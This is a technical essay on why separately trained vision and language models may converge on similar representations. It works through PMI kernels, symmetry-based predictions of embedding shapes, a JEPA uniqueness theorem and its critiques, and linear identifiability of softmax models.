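Adding a constant to PMI turned it into a table of dot products in the seaside town, but often no constant will do this. Suppose a walker's footsteps mostly alternate between left and right, and the pairs are successive steps. Each of the two same-foot pairs has probability 0.1, and each of the two mixed pairs has probability 0.4. PMI is then −0.916 for a foot with itself and 0.470 for left with right, so the formula for distances gives a squared distance of −2.77 between the two feet. A squared distance can't be negative, and adding a constant to PMI doesn't help because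 the constant cancels from the formula.

Huh and colleagues prove that a suitable constant exists if three conditions hold. No two different states may co-occur more often than by chance, the PMI values of all such pairs must lie within a narrow range δ, and each state must recur near itself at least ρe^(Nδ) times as often as by chance. Here N is the number of states and ρ is the lowest ratio of actual to chance co-occurrence. These conditions leave little structure to represent. With 1,000 equally common states, a state can recur near itself at most 1,000 times as often as by chance. If ρ is 0.5, δ can then be at most 0.0076, so all pairs of different states must be almost equally related. Huh and colleagues call the condition somewhat strict and expect that it can be relaxed. The seaside town example supports this expectation, because it violates the condition and still has an exact solution.

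Real text looks more like the footsteps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted co-occurrences among the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. They worked with a bounded substitute for PMI,

M(a, b) = 2·[P(a, b) − P(a)P(b)] / [P(a, b) + P(a)P(b)]

which is close to PMI for pairs that co-occur about as often as by chance. In the seaside town, for instance, it gives 0.462 and −0.857. On Wikipedia, about half of the eigenvalues of M were negative, although most of them were close to zero, and PMI itself gave a similar picture. Adding a constant to all entries can remove at most one negative eigenvalue.

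How a learner handles the negative part of M depends on its design. A learner with one vector per word can represent only the positive part, so in the footsteps example its best fit gives left and right the same vector. A learner with two vectors per word, like word2vec, can fit M exactly, but the fit determines the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, because the context vectors can undo any such map. Karkada and colleagues show that if the two sets of vectors are balanced when training starts, the word vectors have a specific kernel, in which every negative eigenvalue of M becomes positive. Left and right are then 1.62 apart. So two learners can fit the same counts as well as their designs allow, and one can give two words the same vector while the other gives them different vectors.

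Two further obstacles are limited dimensions and missing data. Levy and Goldberg's optimum assumes enough dimensions for every dot product to take its value independently of the others. In their experiment, with 189,533 words from Wikipedia and one negative pair per positive pair, training with 100 dimensions missed the optimal value of the objective by 31.4%, and with 1,000 dimensions by 7.4%. With too few dimensions, word2vec and ordinary matrix factorisation approximate the same optimum differently, because word2vec's objective gives more weight to frequent pairs while ordinary factorisation weights all pairs equally. Missing data is a problem because most pairs in a large vocabulary never co-occur, and their PMI is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can produce.

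The kernel also contains only pairwise statistics. Two traffic lights that cycle through red, green and amber in opposite orders have the same kernel, because each colour is next to each of the others equally often, but a driver needs to know the order. Huh and colleagues therefore claim only that their learners represent certain pairwise statistics of P(Z). Most of the language models they measure predict the next token from everything before it, which is a different objective from sorting pairs, so for those models the derivation is an analogy that needs experimental support.

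### Colours in pixels and in sentences

Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colour. For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with the pixels in each pair at most four pixels apart. They sorted the colours into bins and treated the bins only as labels, so the numbers that encode the colours could not influence the result. They then computed the PMI of every pair of colours and looked for positions in three dimensions at which colours with high PMI lie close together.

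The language experiment put each of 20 colour words into three short sentences, such as "This color is red." Two language models, one trained contrastively and one trained to fill in missing words, converted the sentences into vectors. The distances between those vectors gave two more three-dimensional layouts. All three layouts roughly resembled CIELAB, a standard colour space in which equal distances are meant to match equal differences in perceived colour.

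The resemblance is suggestive, but the test is lenient. Huh and colleagues present it as a set of pictures, after rotating, reflecting, shifting and scaling each layout to fit CIELAB as well as possible. They computed the image layout directly from co-occurrence counts, without a trained vision model. Colour is also an unusually favourable case. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours because surfaces are smooth and shading is gradual, and few other concepts have a physical similarity that shows up so directly in what appears side by side.

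The language half follows *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021), which found that even simple co-occurrence counts of colour words correspond to perceptual colour space, and that vectors from language models correspond more closely. Warm colours matched better than cool ones. Colour words that tend to appear in fixed combinations with other words matched worse, as one would expect if the vectors record usage, because such phrases add co-occurrences that have little to do with how the colour looks.

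*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a more recent study, finds less agreement with perception. Models trained only on text learn a compact arrangement of colours that different languages partly share, but it matches CIELAB only weakly. Where there is a match, it is strongest in the middle layers and falls sharply towards the output. For colour, then, the representations appear to agree with one another more than with what people see.

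### Circles and trees from word counts

If similarity records co-occurrence, we should be able to predict the shape of a set of word vectors from co-occurrence counts alone. Karkada and colleagues do this for words that lie along a continuous scale, such as months. They assume a symmetry: how strongly two months are associated depends only on the time between them, so January and February are as strongly associated as June and July.

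Each row of the co-occurrence table for the twelve months is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves around the year. The slowest wave completes one cycle per year and comes as a cosine and a sine. Plotting the months along this pair gives a circle, to which faster waves add smaller ripples. If association decays exponentially with time, at a rate set by a length σ (in half-years), the wave with n cycles per year has amplitude proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²). For σ = 1, the second wave is about half as large as the first. A scale with two ends, such as the years of history, gives an open curve instead of a circle.

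Word vectors trained on Wikipedia had the predicted shapes. The internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, also had them for months, years from 1700 to 2020, and the 48 contiguous US states. A related model that turns whole texts into vectors matched the prediction for the states. The theory predicted the relative sizes of the waves well but usually did not predict their absolute size, an error Karkada and colleagues attribute to the negative eigenvalues.

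In an experiment that bears directly on the shared-distribution problem, Karkada and colleagues replaced the co-occurrence of every pair of months with its chance value, so that the counts contained no direct information about how months relate to each other. Word vectors with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle in the correct order. The information came from other words that go with particular months, such as "ski" with December and "beach" with August. Ten such seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but number words were not. The season affects many words, and the eigenvalues it produces grow with the number of those words, so changing the 144 entries for pairs of months has little effect on them.

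Two collections of text can therefore differ in many individual counts and still give similar vectors, provided the same underlying variables, such as season or location, run through both. This weakens the requirement that the two distributions be equal, at least for the strongest patterns. It doesn't apply to the guidebook and the camera, because they differ in their strongest pattern. The effect also depends on having too few dimensions to fit every count. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors would reproduce the altered entries, up to the treatment of negative eigenvalues. In this setting, limiting the number of dimensions helps preserve agreement, contrary to what the capacity hypothesis would suggest.

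A similar argument applies to categories. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words co-occur more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They prove that if association is positive and falls steadily with distance in a symmetric tree, the leading eigenvectors split the tree from coarse to fine. For a small tree of organisms, they fitted the association at distance d as 1.967·e^(−1.235d). This formula gives eigenvalues of 2.71 for the split between plants and animals and 1.80 for that between birds and fish, so a model with limited dimensions would learn the broad division first.

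Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on many trees of 15 words. Word vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score each possible next token, both matched it much better than a comparison with shuffled labels. They left out ambiguous words, and they note that their theory, like that of Karkada and colleagues, covers word vectors but not how transformers learn.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the symmetry argument to any group of transformations, which leads to other shapes. In 371 Bach chorales, the association between two chords stays nearly the same when both move up or down by the same interval, or when both are turned upside down. The predicted arrangement of the 24 major and minor chords matched vectors computed from the chorales with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. For stars and other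 objects in the sky, the symmetry is that of a sphere. Storan and colleagues found the predicted wave patterns in five of the seven large language models they examined. Counts from only four old astronomy books (131,000 tokens) placed the objects near their true positions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.55.

This is the best evidence that co-occurrence influences real language models, because the theories predict which shapes should appear. However, most of it consists of patterns in text models that match those predictions, and none of these experiments compares a language model with a vision model. They support the claim that similarity follows the statistics of the text, but they don't show whether images have the same statistics.

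### A statistic of the data or a picture of reality

Some critics accept the mathematics but object to the conclusion that Huh and colleagues draw from it. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that the derivation compares inputs only with each other, and that its endpoint is a co-occurrence statistic of the process that generates the data. The derivation doesn't need the idea of a reality behind the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the paper proposes instead that vision and language line up because people use both in the same activities, under the same physical constraints. On this view, the shared geometry reflects human practice at a particular time and will change as that practice changes.

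Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion through an older problem in the philosophy of mind. A brain state that occurs when someone sees a dog also correlates with a pattern of light on the retina, and it sometimes occurs when the person sees a horse in bad light. Correlation alone doesn't settle which of these the state represents. Likewise, the coordinate in the seaside town that separates sun from rain would separate closed umbrellas from open ones just as well. Landau and Keren think an answer would have to come from the role the state plays in the rest of the system, which alignment scores do not measure.

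Huh and colleagues anticipated part of this. They allow an event to be any variable that indexes observations, with no further physical meaning. In a footnote, they suggest that this may be closer to what Plato intended, since some scholars read his cave allegory as a rejection of any true world state. The joint distribution of the indices would then be the Platonic reality.

This reply leaves the derivation intact, because no step depends on what z is. But it makes agreement with reality much easier to achieve. If reality is the distribution of observations, a model that captures the statistics of its data agrees with reality by definition, and the camera and the guidebook have different realities. The remaining empirical question is whether images and text share one distribution. Landau and Keren consider the modest reading defensible. But they note that Huh and colleagues also compare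 their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that successful sciences come ever closer to the truth, and this comparison requires more than shared statistics.

The word vectors show both influences. The vectors for historical years follow a smooth curve, as the passage of time would suggest, except for kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has many articles. The objects in the astronomy books lie on a sphere because that is how the sky looks from Earth, although stars that are neighbours on that sphere can be hundreds of light-years apart.

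## Shared training pairs: a theorem for separately trained modalities and its critics

Photographs and guidebooks lead to different representations when they pair different scenes. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved a theorem for image and text models that train separately but whose positive pairs relate the same world states. The two models learn the same representation up to a rotation, provided that the training problem has only one solution apart from rotations. They only have to find the strongest patterns in the pairs, whereas the PMI argument requires them to reproduce every co-occurrence count.

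### Pulling pairs together without collapse

The theorem concerns joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). A JEPA turns two related inputs into vectors and learns to predict one vector from the other, instead of predicting pixels or words. Balestriero and LeCun analyse a version that predicts the two vectors to be equal, so training pulls together the vectors of each pair of related inputs, called a positive pair.

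A model could achieve this by giving every input the same vector, a failure that researchers call collapse. Whitening prevents it. Over all inputs, each of the model's k coordinates must have mean 0 and variance 1, and no two coordinates may be correlated. The model therefore minimises

E‖f(x) − f(x′)‖², subject to E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] = I

where x and x′ form a positive pair. Whitening also obliges the model to use all k coordinates to the same extent, even if the pairs give no guidance about what to put in some of them.

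### The proof and the spectral gap

The idealised world has finitely many states, and state z occurs with probability p(z). As in the PMI argument, states and observations correspond one-to-one. A positive pair shows states z and z′ with probability π(z, z′), which is the same in both modalities.

Let g be the one-to-one function that turns a state z into a photograph. An image model f gives each state the vector h(z) = f(g(z)). Because g is one-to-one, every way of assigning vectors to states corresponds to exactly one image model, and the loss of f on photographs equals the loss of h on states. The same holds for a text model. Both models therefore solve the same optimization problem, which is defined on states rather than on pixels or words. If all solutions of that problem are rotations of one another, the trained models agree up to a rotation. The argument works for any number of modalities,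 but it assumes unlimited data, perfect training and encoders that can express any function.

It remains to show that the solutions differ only by rotations. Under whitening, the loss expands to

E‖h(z) − h(z′)‖² = 2k − 2 Σⱼ E[hⱼ(z)hⱼ(z′)]

The model thus needs k uncorrelated features of the world, each as strongly correlated as possible between the two members of a pair. The normalised pair matrix

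A(z, z′) = π(z, z′) / √(p(z)p(z′))

contains the answer. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 and belongs to the constant feature, which whitening excludes. Each further eigenvalue, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, is the correlation that one feature keeps across a pair. The best representation uses the features with the k largest values, for a loss of 2 Σᵢ(1 − μᵢ). If μₖ is strictly greater than μₖ₊₁, only one k-dimensional space of features is optimal, and any two whitened sets of coordinates for that space differ by a rotation. This strict difference is the spectral gap. Without it, two models can choose different features and do equally well.

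### The seaside town with one, two and three dimensions

In the town with four scenes, two photographs in a pair usually show the same weather, but the place in one is independent of the place in the other. The matrix A has entries of 0.4 for scenes with the same weather and 0.1 for scenes with different weather, so its eigenvalues are 1, 0.6, 0 and 0.

A one-dimensional model has to represent the weather, assigning +1 to sunny scenes and −1 to rainy ones, or the reverse. Its loss is 0.8, because a fifth of the pairs differ in weather and the two scenes in each of those pairs are a squared distance of 4 apart. Representing the place instead would give a loss of 2, because half of the pairs differ in place.

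The pairs don't determine the second dimension, since the remaining eigenvalues are all 0, but whitening still forces the model to fill it. One model might give the sunny beach √2, the sunny street −√2 and both rainy scenes 0. Another might give the two rainy scenes √2 and −√2 and both sunny scenes 0. Both models reach the lowest possible loss, 2.8. The two rainy scenes share a vector in the first model, but in the second they are further from each other than from either sunny scene, so no rotation turns one model into the other. Adding dimensions therefore helps only while the pairs still contain patterns to fill them.

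With three dimensions the solution is unique again, but only trivially. Four scenes allow only three uncorrelated features, so every model uses all three and places the scenes at equal distances. The camera and guidebook representations would then match perfectly whatever pairs were used, and they would encode only that the scenes are distinct.

The theorem tolerates changes in how moments are paired better than the PMI argument does. When the text learner also paired moments two steps apart, its PMI coordinates shrank. In a JEPA, the same change lowers the weather's eigenvalue from 0.6 to 0.48 but leaves the coordinates at ±1. Negative eigenvalues cause no trouble either, because the model ranks them last. But the whitened vectors don't record how strong each pattern is, so weather that lasts for weeks and weather that lasts for hours give the same representation.

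### When the two modalities have different pairs

Real photographs and texts will not have identical pair distributions. If both modalities show each state equally often, Balestriero and LeCun bound the root-mean-square distance between matching vectors, after the best rotation, by

(2√2/δ) · min(√k ‖A₁ − A₂‖₂, ‖A₁ − A₂‖_F)

A₁ and A₂ are the two pair matrices, δ is the spectral gap of either one, ‖·‖₂ is the largest eigenvalue in absolute value, and ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. If the difference between A₁ and A₂ is small and δ is large, the two learned representations are guaranteed to agree closely.

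Suppose a share t of the text pairs in the town follows the guidebook's rule (same place) and the rest follow the camera's (same weather). In the text model, weather then has the eigenvalue 0.6(1 − t) and place has 0.6t. When t is below one half, a one-dimensional text model represents the weather and agrees with the camera exactly. Above one half, it represents the place and no longer agrees with the camera at all. The bound computed from the camera's gap is 2√2·t, which reaches √2, the largest possible distance, at t = one half, where the switch happens.

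In less symmetric worlds, mismatched pairs can also cause gradual disagreement. Balestriero and LeCun generated 300 random worlds and found that the error never exceeded 18% of the bound, so the bound is loose. They did not estimate the pair matrices of real photographs and captions, so the bound does not predict a particular alignment score for such data.

### Detail that only one modality contains

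So far, each state has had one photograph and one caption. In reality, a state can be photographed from different viewpoints and described in different words, and neither the viewpoint nor the wording appears in the other modality. Whether a model keeps such details depends on the pairs used to train it. Balestriero and LeCun call a pair a good view if it consists of two separate observations, such as two people's captions of one scene, and a bad view if it consists of two corrupted copies of one observation, such as two crops of a photograph or two fragments of a caption.

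Suppose that two crops of one photograph preserve the viewpoint with a correlation of 0.9 but the weather with only 0.6, because many crops miss the sky. A one-dimensional model trained on these crops represents the viewpoint, and no caption model can match that representation. Two separately taken photographs have unrelated viewpoints, so a model trained on such pairs gains nothing by encoding viewpoint.

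In general, if a model uses r of its k dimensions for detail of this kind, its mean squared distance from any whitened representation in the other modality is at least 2r, even after the best rotation. For two completely unrelated representations, this distance is 2k. For dimensions that mix scene and detail, the corresponding bound is 2k(1 − ρ), where ρ, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much of the representation the scene explains.

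Balestriero and LeCun apply the same idea to language models. To predict the next token y after a context c, such a model typically minimises

−⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ exp⟨h(c), wᵥ⟩

where h(c) is the vector for the context and each token v has its own vector wᵥ. The first term pulls the context towards the token that follows it, and the second prevents collapse. Next-token prediction thus has the form of a JEPA whose pairs consist of a passage and its continuation. Both come from the same document and share its author's style, so they resemble bad views.

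The resemblance is only partial. A language model has separate vectors for contexts and tokens and doesn't whiten them, and its objective fixes the representation at best up to an invertible linear map. Balestriero and LeCun therefore treat poor alignment with vision as a prediction to test. They also suggest that more text might help because descriptions of the same scene sometimes lead to the same next word, which links them indirectly, but linking many descriptions this way takes a great deal of text.

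### Experiments with identical texts

To test the prediction, Balestriero and LeCun trained three text encoders on the same captions from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. One encoder was trained on pairs of different captions of a photograph, another on masked fragments of a single caption, and the third by next-token prediction. None was trained on images. The table gives their mutual nearest-neighbour scores (k = 10) with an image JEPA trained separately on the same photographs, and with DINOv2, an existing image model. The last column gives scores for larger encoders trained on web texts and tested on the Wikipedia benchmark of Huh and colleagues.

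| Training of the text encoder | Flickr30k, image JEPA | Flickr30k, DINOv2 | Web texts, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good views | 0.062 | 0.232 | 0.184 |
| Bad views | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.042 | 0.122 | 0.111 |

Good views scored highest each time. Giving the next-token model two captions of the same photograph in one sequence raised its score only from 0.042 to 0.043, so pairing the captions does little by itself. Measurements of the Flickr30k encoders also fit the account of modality-specific detail. In the 32 leading dimensions, ρ was 0.80 for good views, 0.66 for bad views and 0.61 for next-token prediction. But wording explains at most part of the disagreement, because even the good-view encoder had an error of 33.5 against DINOv2, compared with a lower bound of 12.6 from ρ and an error of 64 for unrelated representations.

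A test on video clips distinguishes the effect of good training pairs from that of matching pairs. When both modalities used good views (different frames for images, different captions for text), the score was 0.067, compared with 0.039 when neither did. DINOv2, however, learned from crops of single photographs, and it agreed more with an image JEPA trained on crops (0.144) than with one trained on different frames (0.132). The theorem leads one to expect this, since it requires the two models' pairs to match but not to be good in any other sense.

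There is also some evidence that the agreement is a rotation. Balestriero and LeCun built an image captioner by fitting a map on Flickr30k pairs from DINOv2's vectors to the space of a text encoder, then decoding the mapped vectors into sentences. An unrestricted linear map gave slightly better captions than a rotation on new Flickr30k images (0.531 against 0.504 on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions), but much worse ones on a different collection, COCO (0.635 against 0.802). Part of the rotation's advantage may be that it has fewer free parameters and so overfits less.

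### What the results imply about scale

The web experiments bear on the claim that scale drives convergence. Each training item was a web image's original description plus two longer captions written by an image-captioning model. A text encoder with 109 million parameters reached 0.109 on the Wikipedia benchmark after 21.6 million good-view samples. With next-token prediction, the same encoder needed 900 million samples, about 42 times as many, to reach 0.111. With 900 million good-view samples, it reached 0.184, above the 0.154 of Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 660 times as many parameters.

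The saving in text is a factor of 14, not 42, because each good-view sample contains three texts. The next-token run might also have reached 0.111 sooner, but Balestriero and LeCun did not score its earlier stages. A comparison at equal sample size is safer. After 21.6 million samples, a smaller encoder scored 0.108 with good views and 0.071 with next-token prediction.

The figure of 0.184 is the average of three training runs. A fourth run, which doubled the weight on the term that prevents collapse, reached only 0.121, and the researchers chose the weight for the later runs after seeing that result. The average of all four runs is 0.168, still higher than the score of any language model they tested.

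The source of the texts matters more. The captioning model sees images through an encoder trained on image–text pairs, so its captions indirectly carry information about vision. With about 2 million images, good views scored 0.107 on all three texts. Good views scored only 0.060 when the generated captions were replaced with a text-only language model's paraphrase of the original description, barely above the 0.055 for bad views of the original description alone. With 50 million images and only the two generated captions, good views scored 0.096 and bad views 0.092. The lead over Qwen2.5-72B therefore depends on these captions as well as on the choice of pairs.

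Even so, the results are evidence against size as the main cause. The capacity hypothesis does not explain why a small encoder would align better with vision than a far larger language model. The amount of data still matters, but its effect depends on the pairs. Increasing the number of images from 0.4 million to 51 million, with the number of training samples fixed, raised the score from 0.090 to 0.115 with good views but left it between 0.054 and 0.057 with bad ones. Larger language models also tend to score higher, as Huh and colleagues found, but the improvement is uneven. Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters scored between 0.118 and 0.130.

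### Pairs that never connect two states

*Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026), which appeared a few weeks after the theorem, identified a problem with its motivating example. If both members of every pair show the same scene, and each observation determines its world state, then z′ always equals z, so the matrix A is the identity and all its eigenvalues are 1. Every whitened function of the state then has zero loss, and there is no spectral gap unless k is at its trivial maximum, one less than the number of states.

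Suppose each pair consists of two photographs of the same place in the seaside town, taken in the same weather. One model could represent only the weather and another only the place. Both are optimal with one dimension, but they are uncorrelated, and their mean squared distance is 2 even if the sign of either is flipped. More generally, if there are at least 2k + 1 states, two optimal k-dimensional models can have a mean squared distance of 2k, the same as unrelated representations. With 60 states and 8 dimensions, a single solution and its rotations form a 28-dimensional set, whereas the set of all solutions has 436 dimensions.

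A model trained on same-state pairs learns to ignore whatever differs within a pair, such as the wording of two captions of one scene. But the pairs contain no information about which scenes are alike, so when a model has too few dimensions to represent every distinction between scenes, the pairs give no basis for choosing which to keep.

Li does not claim that the theorem is false. Its formal statement allows any symmetric pair distribution, including pairs that connect different but related states, such as successive moments in the seaside town. With such pairs a gap can exist, and the conclusion then follows. The objection applies to the reading in which both observations in a pair come from the same state. The phrase "two observations of one scene" suggests this reading, and the Flickr30k pairs seem to fit it. Under the broader reading the theorem is sound, but nobody has shown that real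 pairs have the gap it needs.

Real captions also violate the premise that observations determine their states, since "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge this and say that none of their experiments meets the theorem's conditions exactly. But incomplete observations can also restore uniqueness within one modality. Li shows that a model trained on them learns the features that correlate most strongly between two observations of the same state, and that the solution is unique up to a rotation if the k-th largest correlation is strictly greater than the next.

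Suppose captions in the town always report the weather correctly but name the wrong place 10% of the time. Two captions of the same scene then have a correlation of 1 for weather and 0.64 for place, so every one-dimensional text model must represent the weather. If photographs show both perfectly, a one-dimensional image model could represent either. Retrained text models would therefore agree with one another but might not agree with image models.

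The objection does not affect the bound on the error from modality-specific detail, because that bound does not require a gap. But the bound does not guarantee that two models agree. A model of the weather and a model of the place both ignore wording and viewpoint, so the bound on their error is zero, although they have nothing in common. The experiments are still evidence that the choice of pairs affects alignment, but they don't test the theorem. The trained encoders aligned far above chance, so something beyond the idealised objective probably limited which representations they learned. Overlapping captions may connect different scenes, and networks may tend to give similar inputs similar vectors. Balestriero and LeCun concede that training on finite data relies on the network's own biases.

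### When a Gaussian target rewards irrelevant detail

The theorem and the experiments also differ in how they prevent collapse. Instead of exact whitening, the trained encoders used a penalty that pushes the whole distribution of vectors towards a Gaussian (a bell curve in every direction). Balestriero and LeCun assume uniqueness for this penalty without proving it, and Xu (2026), in *Good Views Are Not Enough*, constructs cases in which the assumption fails.

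Xu's smallest world is in effect the seaside town, except that the weather matches in 75% of pairs instead of 80%. Place counts as irrelevant detail because it is independent between the members of a pair. A one-dimensional model that represents only the weather can output just two values, which fit a bell curve badly. Xu proves that every such model has a loss above 0.417. A model that outputs 1.3 and 0.1 for the two sunny scenes and −1.3 and −0.1 for the two rainy ones has a loss below 0.369, because its better fit lowers the loss by more than separating scenes with the same weather raises it.

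Every optimal model must therefore give the two places different values in at least one kind of weather. Swapping those two values within that kind of weather leaves the loss unchanged, but the new representation differs from the original by more than a change of sign. So even with good views, the model may keep the detail and the solution may not be unique.

Adding exact whitening does not always remove irrelevant detail. In a second construction, with 513 scenes and 512 dimensions, Xu combines whitening with the Gaussian penalty and proves that every optimum still retains some. The guaranteed amount is only 0.015% of the variance, and the world is artificial, with half of all observations showing just two scenes. The proof refutes exact agreement for this objective but does not show how much detail real models keep.

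Xu also shows that better alignment can come with worse prediction. In a small simulated task, the next token depended on both the scene and a detail that varied between observations of it. A whitened JEPA matched the scene almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.004, and more closely than a model trained on next-token prediction. But a linear readout from the JEPA predicted tokens worse, with a loss of 0.674 nats per token compared with 0.387 for the next-token model. When the token did not depend on the detail, the JEPA did slightly better. A language model that aligns poorly with vision may therefore be keeping information that its task requires.

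### Finding the rotation without matched examples

Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't identify the rotation between two models. Balestriero and LeCun prove that k matched examples are enough to find this rotation if their vectors span all k dimensions. It can't be found from the means and correlations of unmatched data, because a whitened representation stays whitened under any rotation.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) ask when unpaired data could be enough to align representations, in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*. They point out that whitened JEPAs provably share distances only on a common set of training points, and only if they train with the same pairs. A Gaussian target makes alignment harder, because a perfect Gaussian looks the same after any rotation.

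They instead define the distance between two internal vectors as the length of the shortest path between the corresponding inputs, along the surface on which the data lie. Any two models of the same data share these distances if each gives every input a distinct vector and the mapping is smooth in both directions. Syrota and colleagues prove that unmatched data then determine the map between the models if and only if the data have no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement other than the identity that preserves both the distances and the distribution. Points spread evenly over a sphere have many symmetries, but adding three unequal clusters in suitable positions removes them all. In general, an arbitrarily small change to a distribution is enough to remove every symmetry.

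Mirroring a collection of face photographs barely changes it, and this near-symmetry can cause errors when aligning models without matched examples. In 35 such attempts to align pairs of face models, the method succeeded 28 times and matched faces to their mirror images the other seven times.

This result assumes much of what a theory of convergence would have to explain. Smooth models that never merge different inputs already agree up to an invertible recoding, and the shared distances come from the data rather than the models' own geometry. Syrota and colleagues compared models of simple images that made different assumptions about how their internal vectors are distributed. Distances measured through the data had correlations above 0.97 between models, while ordinary distances between the vectors had correlations of only 0.71 and 0.61 on the two image collections. The theory also covers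 only models of one kind of data, so it does not establish whether distances between photographs match distances between sentences.

Balestriero and LeCun aligned images and captions without matched examples, using an existing method that compares the shapes of the two sets of vectors. With the good-view encoder, an average of 1.8% of candidates lay closer to an item than its true partner did. The figure was 2.6% for bad views and 28.7% for next-token prediction on the same texts. Chance is 50%. The vectors of real scenes are evidently still irregular enough to determine the rotation between the two sets, even when training pushes them towards a symmetric target.

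## Identifiability up to a linear map, and what happens when predictions are only nearly equal

Whitening limits the solutions of a JEPA to rotations of one another, but language models and image classifiers usually train without it. For such models, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two models agree on the probability of every output for every input, their last hidden layers agree up to an invertible linear map. The predictions need not be correct, so the result is about statistical identifiability, the agreement of models with one another.

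### From equal predictions to a matrix

The theorem covers models built from two functions. One turns an input x into a vector f(x) of M numbers, the embedding. The other gives each possible output y a vector g(y) of the same length, the output vector. The model's probability for y is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all candidate outputs y′. In a language model, x is the text so far, f(x) is the last hidden layer, and g(y) holds the weights that score token y. In an image classifier, g(y) holds the weights that score class y. Some contrastive methods have the same form, with a second network computing g. Roeder and colleagues count GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT among the members of this family, but not word2vec, which applies a further nonlinear step to the score.

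To prove the theorem, pick one output y₀ as a reference. Dividing the probability of another output by that of y₀ cancels the sum, which leaves

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

The left side, the log-odds of y against y₀, depends only on the predictions. A second model with the same predictions, embedding f′ and output vectors g′ therefore satisfies

f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀))

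Now take M outputs besides y₀ and make their difference vectors the columns of two matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). If L is invertible,

f(x) = A f′(x), with A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

Only output vectors enter A, so the same matrix works for every input. If L′ is invertible too, so is A.

The inverse transpose of A relates the output vectors of the two models, which keeps the dot products equal. This relation holds only after subtracting the reference vector from each output vector, because adding the same vector to all of a model's output vectors doesn't change its probabilities. Roeder and colleagues leave out this shift, but Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) include it in their version of the proof in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*

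As a two-dimensional check, suppose two models choose among three tokens. The first model's output vectors are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second's are (1, 1), (1.25, 1) and (1.25, 2). The table gives each model's embeddings of three contexts.

| Context | Embedding, first model | Embedding, second model | Probabilities of the three tokens in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
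| q | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 |
| r | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0.107, 0.107, 0.787 |

With the first token as the reference, L is the identity, and L′ᵀ has the rows (0.25, 0) and (0.25, 1). This is also the matrix A, and it maps (4, −1) to (1, 0). It also works for a context that wasn't used to find it. If the second model embeds a fourth context at (2, 1), the first must embed it at (0.5, 1.5), and both then give log-odds of 0.5 and 1.5. The models make identical predictions, but p's nearest neighbour is q in the first and r in the second, because a linear map can change relative distances.

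### The diversity condition

The proof needs M + 1 outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. A large vocabulary makes this condition easy to meet. The smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 units in its last hidden layer, so M = 768 and 769 suitable tokens are enough. The condition can still fail if all 50,000 output vectors lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, but Roeder and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because random initial weights avoid it with probability 1.

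Classifiers with few classes fail the condition. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, so if the last hidden layer has 512 units, at least 503 directions have no effect on any probability. Two networks could therefore make identical predictions even if one encoded the colour of the sky in those directions and the other encoded nothing there.

The component of f(x) that lies in the span of the output differences would still be a linear function of f′(x), by the same algebra with a pseudoinverse in place of the inverse. Marconato and colleagues developed a general theorem of this kind, which Nelson and colleagues summarise as linear identifiability on a subspace of the representation. The theorem also allows for models of different widths. An invertible matrix can't relate the representations of a classifier with 512 units and one with 256, but the two can still match up to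 a linear map on the nine or fewer dimensions that affect their predictions.

The argument applies only to the last hidden layer, because the log-odds are a linear function of the representation only at that layer. Any earlier layer can be recoded without changing the predictions if the later layers are flexible enough to undo the recoding.

### When training leads to equal predictions

Two models are trained toward the same predictions only if their data give the same conditional probabilities. Language models trained on different text meet this condition approximately at best. A vision model and a language model don't have the same set of outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to the cross-modal agreement that Huh and colleagues measured.

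Even with identical data, perfect training makes predictions equal only under certain conditions, which Nelson and colleagues work out. The network must be flexible enough to reach the best approximation to the true probabilities that its form allows, and this approximation must be unique. For language models, every token must also have positive probability after every context, since otherwise the best log-odds would be infinite.

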